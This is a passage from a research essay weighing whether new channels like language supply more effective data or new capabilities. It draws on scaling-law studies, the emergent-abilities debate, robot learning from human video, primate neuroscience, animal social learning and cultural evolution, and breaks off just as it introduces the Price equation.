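An internal vector has far more raw capacity than a token. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a token could carry at most 15.6 bits. The largest version of GPT-2 used internal vectors of 1,600 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector can hold 25,600 bits, about 1,600 times as much. But this is an upper limit, and much of that capacity may carry nothing useful.

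Drexler's full report, *QNRs* (2021), gives another reason for calling natural language "a poor medium" for neural networks: its vocabulary is not differentiable. When a network makes an error, training works out how a slight change in each parameter would have reduced it. If one model sends another a word, a slight change in the sender either leaves the word the same or replaces it with a different one, so the receiver's error gives no smooth direction for improving the sender. If the message is a vector, a slight change in the sender shifts the message slightly, and training can adjust both models together. The new channel therefore changes how the two models can learn, as well as carrying more information.

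Greater expressive power does not guarantee a practical gain, and Drexler says a longer argument is needed to show that QNRs would strongly outperform human language. The prospectus reports no experiment, though researchers have since tried passing internal states between models. Drexler's proposal is also in some tension with Kulveit's view that symbolic language works well partly because it is digital and robust. A misheard word is often easy to correct, but small errors in a vector can build up as it passes from model to model. Drexler allows for storing vectors as entries in a fixed vocabulary, which would restore some protection against such errors.

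His larger aim is a shared literature for machines. In his view, the language models of 2021 could read enormous amounts but wrote little worth keeping as a contribution to knowledge. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he forecasts that future AI systems will likely use QNRs to store, share and apply large bodies of knowledge. Such a store would give AI systems a channel between generations, and possibly the conditions for the kind of search Kulveit describes.

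### What changes of architecture have done to scaling curves

Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different brain or without language, but AI developers have changed their methods many times, and researchers have measured how the changes affected scaling curves.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of each dataset. Better model designs lowered the error but left almost unchanged the exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as data grows. In character prediction, the errors from two training algorithms, SGD and Adam, differed by about 5% at every dataset size. At the exponent they measured, using the better algorithm is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data, whatever the dataset size.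 Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

All the language models they compared were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer instead keeps a representation of every token in the passage and uses attention to draw on the relevant ones. Attention is in effect a new channel within the model, from each earlier token directly to the current prediction.

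Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage, but worse on later tokens. One would expect a better channel from the past to help on later tokens, since those near the start have little past to draw on. Changing the shape of a transformer mattered far less. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

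Byrnes cites this comparison as evidence that different methods have different curves of performance against compute. But Kaplan and colleagues plotted the results against model size, so the comparison does not quite support his point. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made the comparison against compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without four post-2017 improvements. The table lists their exponents beside the earlier ones. Only exponents in the same row are comparable, because the two teams measured different things.

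| Change of method | Exponent before | Exponent after | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to recurrent highway network (words) | 0.066 | 0.066 | data | Hestness and colleagues |
| SGD to Adam (characters) | 0.094 | 0.095 | data | Hestness and colleagues |
| Early to modern transformer | 0.089 | 0.093 | compute | Gundlach and colleagues |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 | 0.093 | compute | Gundlach and colleagues |

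The switch from LSTM to transformer changed how loss scales with compute more than later improvements to the transformer did. If a transformer reaches some loss with compute C, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to reach the same loss. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by about 2.4. For the later improvements, the same calculation gives only 1.1.

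Gundlach and colleagues express the gap as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. The gain was 7.9 at the weaker of the two performance levels they compared and 29 at the stronger. They estimate a gain of about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017, and extrapolate to 352 for those of 2023, after adjusting for how developers then divided compute between model size and data.

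The figure for 2023 is very uncertain. No model in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the curve fixed at a point they had measured, their estimate of total progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better tuning might narrow the gap. In particular, the LSTMs may have been handicapped by a setting that let corrections during training reach back only 32 tokens, while a transformer learned from passages of 128.

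An advantage can grow with scale even if the way of computing stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised, gave a further factor of 3.7 by 2023. That gain also grows at large scales, although the network stays the same. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that changes in the training data can alter the slope too, so a steeper line alone does not show that the way of computing changed.

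Even in the switch from LSTM to transformer, both curves fell smoothly as compute grew, and the jump came from moving from one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth. A developer who switched in 2017 could in principle have got the whole gain at once. A forecast based only on the LSTM curve would have missed it, however accurately that curve described LSTMs.

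A change of method can also show up only as a constant multiplier, as the switch from SGD to Adam did. This can happen even when the system has gained a new ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a new mechanism helps with only one token in a hundred, but makes the correct answer there 2.7 times as likely. The average loss then falls by 0.01. For Chinchilla, whose data term was 0.075, that drop would look like training on about 1.5 times as much text. A smooth curve therefore does not by itself refute Kulveit's view, but it does not support it either, since extra data alone would produce the same curve. To distinguish a new ability from the effect of more data, researchers need to look at the tokens or tasks that the new mechanism should help with, as the comparison of early and late tokens did.

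Small experiments may not reveal which changes will matter most. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain, and only the move away from LSTMs clearly changed the slope. They warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small trial, and that some methods might do worse than existing ones until trained with far more compute.

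## The view that apparent jumps come from thresholds and scoring

Pope and Kulveit disagree about what a new channel supplies, but both accept that human ability rose sharply. In AI, researchers usually infer a jump from test scores. However, a channel may improve a model steadily while its score stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. This can happen because the test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, or because the skill needs several parts that are useless on their own.

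If a problem has ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.80, independently of the others, solves 11% of such problems (0.80^10). At 0.95 per step, it solves 60%. Its accuracy on single steps has risen by less than a fifth, but its score is more than five times as high. At 0.50 per step, it would solve one problem in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten, and the ability would look absent.

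Suppose the loss on each step, calculated as for a token, shrinks as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.34. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% would then take about 75 times as much data. A new channel equivalent to ten times as much data would raise accuracy per step from 80% to 90%, and the score from 11% to 36%.

Problems with many steps also need much more data than single steps to reach a given score. With ten steps, the loss per step has to be a tenth as large for the same score, which takes 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as much data. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) generalizes this result. If a test gives credit only when k items are all correct, the visible threshold rises by a factor of k^(1/α), where α is the exponent with which the error on each item shrinks. In the paper's experiments on trained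 models, scores that required several correct items jumped, while scores for single items rose gradually.

### The claim of emergence and the reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

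One of their examples shows that more scale can be enough to produce a leap, without a new kind of system. GPT-3 failed a test of understanding words in context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance on the test without any such change.

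Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that sudden abilities mostly come from the researcher's choice of score. Their explanation works like the ten-step calculation, with model size N in place of data. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, the chance of getting L tokens in a row right is about

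(exp(−(N/c)^α))^L.

For large L, this stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L · (1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)), changes much more gently.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of this view on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by how far each was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly. Additional test questions showed that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance.

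The pattern extended to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, where over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that bigger models do perform better, but that he saw no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

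Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because they couldn't use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply, and because some abilities also appeared suddenly on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that a single mistake could make wrong.

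A jump in an all-or-nothing score can also be a real change for the people who use the model. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues gives forecasters a smoother quantity to track, but it does not remove the change in usefulness.

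### Thresholds that smoother scoring does not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets. Models with the same pre-training loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

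On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models stayed near the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

Right-or-wrong marking did not cause the plateau on the two exams. Du and colleagues rescored them by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which should reveal gradual progress, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. An early improvement in the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used as evidence against emergence, is therefore weak evidence that a skill is growing.

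What happens at a loss of 2.2 is still unclear. Learning the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect the four late tests are harder. The value of 2.2 has no general meaning, since it depends on the training text and on how the developers split that text into tokens.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar link between loss and ability across many tasks, even with randomised architectures. The link was not always predictable, however, and on some tasks ability did not rise steadily as loss fell. The link also holds only if the mix of training data stays the same. A new channel usually changes that mix, so a threshold measured without the channel may not apply once it is added.

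### Moving a threshold with data

If an ability were tied to a fixed level of general training, a little extra practice would not bring it forward. Snell and colleagues found that it does. They took partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the test task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved the threshold further. A simple formula described the shift:

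E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

E is the pre-training loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues forecast when an ordinary model will acquire the ability by extrapolating the formula down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted it using only the models with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or very near chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against the larger models. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. The method could forecast the threshold up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 times ahead on a grammar test and 1.9 times ahead on a commonsense test. However, an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size.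 For a hard programming test, they forecast that the ability would appear about 0.15 below the loss of the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss. At that rate, an error of 0.1 could mean a model two to three times as large.

Changing the pre-training data also moved the thresholds. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training text, measuring their loss on the same held-out text. On MMLU and the commonsense test, the newer version began to beat chance at a higher loss. So when an ability appears may depend on the kind of data a channel supplies as well as the effective amount.

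Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that the model already had but did not use. In the second case, ordinary tests would detect the ability later than the model acquired it, and a new channel might seem to create an ability that was already there.

### The same training can succeed or fail

Most plots of ability against size show one training run for each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

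Such a split can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump. Suppose failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 90. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60% as models grow, the average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one model per size might see the jump early or late, or see the ability appear at one size and disappear at a larger one.

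In the addition task, both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually over most of the range. But successful runs required at least three layers, and they appeared abruptly at that depth, well before most runs succeeded. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues scored runs by loss instead of exact answers, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created it.

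They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer, then trained it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored roughly at guessing level or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level at 10%. More data and a larger model therefore had much the same effect on how likely a run was to succeed.

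The models in the low group at 10% had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the split mostly reflected the exam's format rather than knowledge of its subjects. Resetting two parts of an already trained model also produces less varied runs than training from scratch would. Still, the loss on exam questions split into clusters while the loss on general training text did not, so a smooth average loss can hide a skill that some models have and others lack.

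Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside models trained from scratch. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size using different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between saved copies about 1,000 training steps apart. All ten runs of each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

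The rise coincided with new patterns of attention to earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the first successful version into the version just before it, which recovered most of the ability. Several patterns had to be present together. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, one part of the network has to attend to the previous token and another has to copy what followed that token earlier.

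This skill needs several parts at once, and the threshold lies in the network itself. Kulveit could call the new attention patterns a piece of software, but these models received only more of the same text, not a new channel. The experiments used small models and mostly measured an ability from a single example, so they don't establish that the abilities of large models arise in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

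### Human video that helps only well-prepared robots

A channel can carry the same information to every receiver but be useful only to those above a certain level of ability. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, writing out a chain of thought beat answering directly only once models reached about 100 billion parameters, but writing out the steps of 8-digit addition helped models as small as 40 million. Training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

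Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report a threshold for learning from video of people. Most of them worked at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose model π0.5 turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. Developers usually train such models on recordings of robots that people steer by remote control. Video of people at work is easier to get, but human hands look and move differently from robot arms.

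The researchers recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software reconstructed the position of their hands and expressed it in roughly the form used for robot movements. The researchers then trained π0.5 on equal parts of human data and robot data from similar tasks, treating people as one more type of robot. Every test included something that only the human recordings covered, such as sorting eggs by colour, which the robots had packed into cartons but never sorted.

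| Task | What only the human data covered | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that had seen different amounts of variety in robot pre-training, to find out when the human video began to help. The models had pre-trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and a final one also had data from other types of robot. Adding human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25% but clear gains at 75% and 100%, and the gains were larger with the other robots included. On the dresser task, it did not help even at 50% and may have done harm. On the egg task, more varied robot pre-training barely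 improved the score on its own, but the score rose sharply when human video was added.

In terms of effective data, the same recordings went from almost useless to nearly as useful as robot data. On the egg and dresser tasks, π0.5 did about as well with human data as with a comparable amount of data from the robot it was controlling. But on clearing a table, it scored 25% with human data and 65% with robot data. Data from another type of robot also fell short on that task, which suggests that human data works much like data from an unfamiliar robot.

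Kulveit's telephone wire fits this result well, since the recordings stayed the same and the receiver became able to use them. But the receiver gained that ability from more varied data, which fits Pope's view. Kareer and colleagues think varied pre-training leads a model to represent human and robot actions in similar ways. In their plots, the two representations were separate in models without robot pre-training and overlapped more as pre-training became more varied. The plots support this explanation but do not test it, because better pre-training in general could produce both the overlap and the scores.

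It is also unclear how sharp the threshold is. With steps of 25 percentage points, a sudden change would look much like a steady climb. The spice and dresser tests were pass-or-fail, but the other two gave credit for each correctly placed object or egg, so pass-or-fail scoring alone can't explain the pattern. The curves show task scores rather than loss, so they don't show whether the model's predictions of movements improved gradually.

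Other teams have tested related claims. *HumanScale* (2026) compared models pre-trained on human video with models pre-trained on the same number of hours of robot data, then gave them all the same further robot training. On unfamiliar tasks, adding more human video kept helping after the gains from more robot data had levelled off. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared the two sources at 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours and reports that human video did better from 500 hours upwards. Both experiments changed the amount of video, so neither tests whether a fixed amount becomes useful only after varied robot pre-training.

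Some systems also benefit from human video almost at once. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a robot trained on 30 minutes of data. Its success rate was 65% when all the data came from robots, 72.5% when human video replaced a quarter of it, and 95% with human video alone. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) collects earlier cases, including EgoMimic, a system that scored 128 points with two hours of robot data and one hour of human data, compared with 74 points with three hours of robot data. The number of demonstrations may explain part of that gain. People gave about 1,400 demonstrations an hour and robots 135, so the mixed training set would have contained about four times as many as the robot-only set.

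These systems probably need so little video because of how they process it. HumanEgo uses a representation designed to be the same for human and robot bodies. According to Kareer and colleagues, methods that learn from small amounts of human data often need engineers to align human and robot data by hand, but the only such step in their own method was a shared format for movements. If so, developers can either build the translation between human and robot bodies themselves or let varied pre-training produce it, and the threshold depends on which they choose.

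### What this view predicts

If scoring alone causes a jump, the jump should disappear when researchers give partial credit to the same answers, and the loss on that task should fall smoothly throughout. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

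If an ability instead appears at a certain loss, the amount of data needed for it should depend on the model's size, and vice versa. For example, suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2. The scaling law as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it has a floor of 1.817, which leaves 0.383 for the combined penalties from limited model size and limited data. A model with a size penalty of 0.2 needs enough data to bring the data penalty down to 0.183. A larger model with a size penalty of 0.1 only needs to bring the data penalty down to 0.283, which takes less than a third as much data.

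A channel that supplies effective data should lower the threshold in the same way, so that smaller models acquire the ability. The strongest evidence against this view would be a channel that causes a sudden drop in the loss on the task itself, at a point that stays the same even with more of the old data or a larger model.

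## What human language and culture show

Pope and Kulveit first disagree about human history, and whether language increased the amount of knowledge that people passed on or changed what their brains could do. In 2023 both sides based their claims mostly on general knowledge about brains, monkeys and early humans. Biologists, psychologists and archaeologists have tested many of those claims.

### A large primate brain

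Pope assumes that human brains improved gradually, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a modest change in design made the difference. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, checked whether the human brain fits the usual primate pattern. None of the senior neuroscientists she surveyed could cite an original source for the textbook figures of 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells. Her laboratory broke brain tissue down into a uniform mixture and counted the cells. The human brain has about as many neurons and other cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, and the cortex's share of neurons is similar in other mammals.

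Brain size alone had misled researchers because primates pack neurons more tightly than rodents do. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with fewer neurons than some smaller primate brains. Total neuron counts can also be misleading. African elephants have 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Humans simply have more neurons than their closest relatives. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees, which agrees with Cannell's threefold difference in size.

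Other papers report changes specific to humans. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* finds about 8% of cortical neurons there in both humans and other primates. The two results measure different things, and a region can take up more space without holding a larger share of the neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which neuron-producing cells spent longer in one phase of division in human tissue than in chimpanzee tissue. This could help explain why humans have more neurons, without any new circuit design.

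Cell counts are also too imprecise to rule out modest departures from the primate pattern. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within a single study, some people had twice as many as others. Even an exact count would not show how neurons are connected or how they learn. *Beyond social learning* describes evidence from single-neuron recordings that human neurons process information more efficiently but less robustly than those of other species, which may make learning more flexible.

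The cell counts therefore make a radical rebuilding of the brain unlikely, but they fit both the gradual growth Pope describes and a small change in how the cortex learns. Byrnes, who believes the cortex runs a simple and powerful algorithm, would not expect such a change to affect the number of cells.

### How much monkeys can copy

Kulveit took mirror neurons as a sign that monkeys already had a wide channel for imitation. If so, one would expect monkeys to imitate well, but researchers long thought they did not. Gross (2006), in *Evolution of Neonatal Imitation*, reported the general belief that monkeys do not use imitation for social learning, even though they have mirror neurons. *Neonatal Imitation in Rhesus Macaques* describes newborn monkeys copying facial gestures, but only for a few days after birth.

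Later experiments were more favorable to Kulveit. Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, trained one marmoset to open a plastic box in an unusual way and let others watch. A statistical analysis of their movements classified 13 of the observers' 14 attempts as the trained marmoset's technique. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques* reports similar copying in vervet monkeys and suggests that researchers may have been too quick to deny mirror neurons a role in imitation.

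Monkeys can therefore copy a movement, but that does not tell us how much they could learn this way. Sorting movements into "like the model's" and "unlike the model's" can show that some information got through, but not how much could. The link to mirror neurons is also uncertain. In humans, *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* found no evidence that mirror areas play a specific role in carrying out actions learned by watching others. Singh and colleagues report that social and solitary learning use largely the same brain machinery in both insects and mammals. Kulveit is probably right that the ability to learn from others is much older than humans, but neither his claim that monkeys had plenty of spare capacity nor Pope's reply that animal channels were full has been tested.

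### Skills that no animal worked out alone

Two experiments published in 2024 challenge the view, held by some biologists, that only humans can learn from others what they could never discover by themselves.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab gave no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. To train demonstrators, the experimenters had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab as well. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, in at most 13.3 hours of shared foraging and without any reward for the first step.

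The five bees that succeeded had all watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes succeeded. Squeezing brought the first step closer to the reward, and an observer following right behind would have made much the same movement. The bees may therefore have used ordinary learning by reward, with the demonstrator giving them an experience they would almost never have had alone.

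van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back to get peanuts. None of the 66 animals managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 others learned the skill, each after being close by for at least nine successful attempts.

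Chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn faster. By the lower estimate of van Leeuwen and colleagues, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. But the data are compatible with anything from 18.5% to 100% of the learning being social, and some chimpanzees watched more than 200 successes without learning. It is also unclear whether the learners copied the technique itself or only learned from watching which objects mattered. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make and use sharp stone tools from human demonstrations.

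Both experiments weaken Pope's premise that an animal's learning is lost when it dies. They also show how a gain like that from more data can amount to a jump in practice. A bee that kept trying for long enough might stumble on the solution, and Bridges and colleagues accept that one in a million might. But bumblebees in one earlier study foraged for 8 days on average, so for most bees a few hours with a demonstrator replaced more experience than they could gather in a lifetime.

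Bees have not built up a culture, partly because their colonies can be short-lived. In temperate regions a bumblebee colony usually lasts only one generation, and the young queens that survive it have little chance to learn from experienced workers. Almost everything the colony has learned is lost, much as in Pope's account. But invention can be rare even where transmission works. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which string-pulling spread from one trained bee to most of a colony's foragers, although hardly any bee discovered it alone.

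### Apes who learned signs

Kulveit's suggestion that wild apes would keep using sign language depends on how much of a language apes can learn. In the best-known failure, Project Nim, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught about 125 signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in the 1970s. They recorded more than 19,000 of his sign combinations and at first believed he was forming sentences. When they studied the films, they found that he mostly signed in response to his teachers and often repeated what they had just signed. His average utterance stayed below two signs, whereas children's sentences grow longer and more complex. His longest utterance had 16 signs, but it mostly repeated requests for an orange.

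If order matters, a vocabulary of 125 signs allows 15,625 two-sign sequences and almost 2 million three-sign sequences. Grammar makes these sequences useful by giving different orders different meanings, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog." Nim seems to have learned the signs without the grammar, so having most of the parts of a language did not let him express this larger range of messages.

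Other researchers blamed the training. Nim had dozens of teachers and spent much of his time in drills, and the team that taught Washoe, an earlier signing chimpanzee, thought he would have conversed better with a more natural upbringing. Washoe's adopted son Loulis learned about 50 signs from other chimpanzees while the people around him used only seven. Signs can therefore pass from ape to ape, as Kulveit's suggestion requires. But Loulis lived in captivity among chimpanzees whom people had trained, and nobody has shown that such a group would keep the signs for many generations or develop a grammar.

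The ape language projects suggest that the human brain had to change in some way before language could have its full effect. A better code can use a channel's spare capacity, as modems did with telephone wires, but only if the receiver can decode it.

### Reasoning before and after a full language

Deaf people in Nicaragua provide a closer test of what language does to a human brain. Until the late 1970s, most of them lived apart from other deaf people and communicated with their families through improvised gestures. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the children began to create a shared sign language. Later pupils learned it from earlier ones and made it richer. The oldest signers therefore had more experience of life than the younger ones but grew up with a less developed language.

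Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested adult and adolescent signers' understanding of false beliefs over two years. A person who understands false beliefs knows that someone will look for a toy where they left it, even if another person has moved it without their knowledge. The test required very little language, so signers would not fail just because they misunderstood the instructions. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking or knowing, and they failed the test. When some of them developed their language further during the two years, their understanding of false beliefs also improved.

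These adults had spent decades among people who sometimes held mistaken beliefs. If more experience were enough, they should have done better than the teenagers. The result suggests that language helped them use information already available to them. It is probably the best human evidence for Kulveit's view.

Pope could answer that conversation also supplies data. Someone who says "she thinks the toy is in the box" reveals a belief that a watcher would have to guess at, and a listener might learn as much from a few hundred such sentences as from years of watching. The sample was small. The signers who improved were also spending time in conversation, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a word for "think" from that of hearing more about what people think. The adults who failed the test may also have had some grasp of false beliefs but been unable to use it reliably in that task.

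The history of the new language also partly supports Byrnes, who cited it as evidence that brains produce language themselves. Children with modern brains needed only decades and each other's company to start building a grammar. The group was necessary too, since isolated deaf people had not created a full language. If such rapid development is typical, ancestors with brains like ours would not have waited hundreds of thousands of years for someone to discover language by chance. However, the children had a head start because they grew up among speaking people in a society that language had shaped, and some of that society's gestures became signs.

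Singh and colleagues add that language lets learners ask about what they don't understand. An apprentice can ask why a blade broke instead of waiting for another accident to reveal the reason. The channel can then carry more useful information in the same number of words. Pope would call this better data, and Kulveit would call it a better protocol. We could not determine which description is right by comparing learning speeds with and without questions.

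### Do more people make better tools?

Cannell argues that a larger population gives each person more effective data. Islands allow a rough test because their populations differ greatly in size and have less contact with outsiders than people on continents do. *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the marine foraging tools of ten island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71.

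The number of tools rose much more slowly than population. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only 5.5 times as many kinds of tool. Across all ten societies, tool numbers rose roughly as population to the power 0.27, so a society with ten times as many people tended to have a little under twice as many tools. The relationship was loose. Yap had 43 kinds of tool with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. Tool counts don't measure effective data, since one invention may be worth far more than another, but they show no sign of a sudden change at any population size.

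Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, argue that the wider theory's models linking population size to technology work only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with much of the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Earlier tests on continental societies had found no effect of population size. Kline and Boyd considered those tests unfair because they had no data on contact between groups, and the effect should depend on how many people share ideas. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory hard to test for prehistoric people, whose contacts are mostly unknown.

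Even a clear effect of population size would not settle the dispute, because Kulveit would also expect a search run on more brains to find more. Telling the two accounts apart would require knowing where the improvements came from.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how to separate two sources with the Price equation, which biologists use to study selection:

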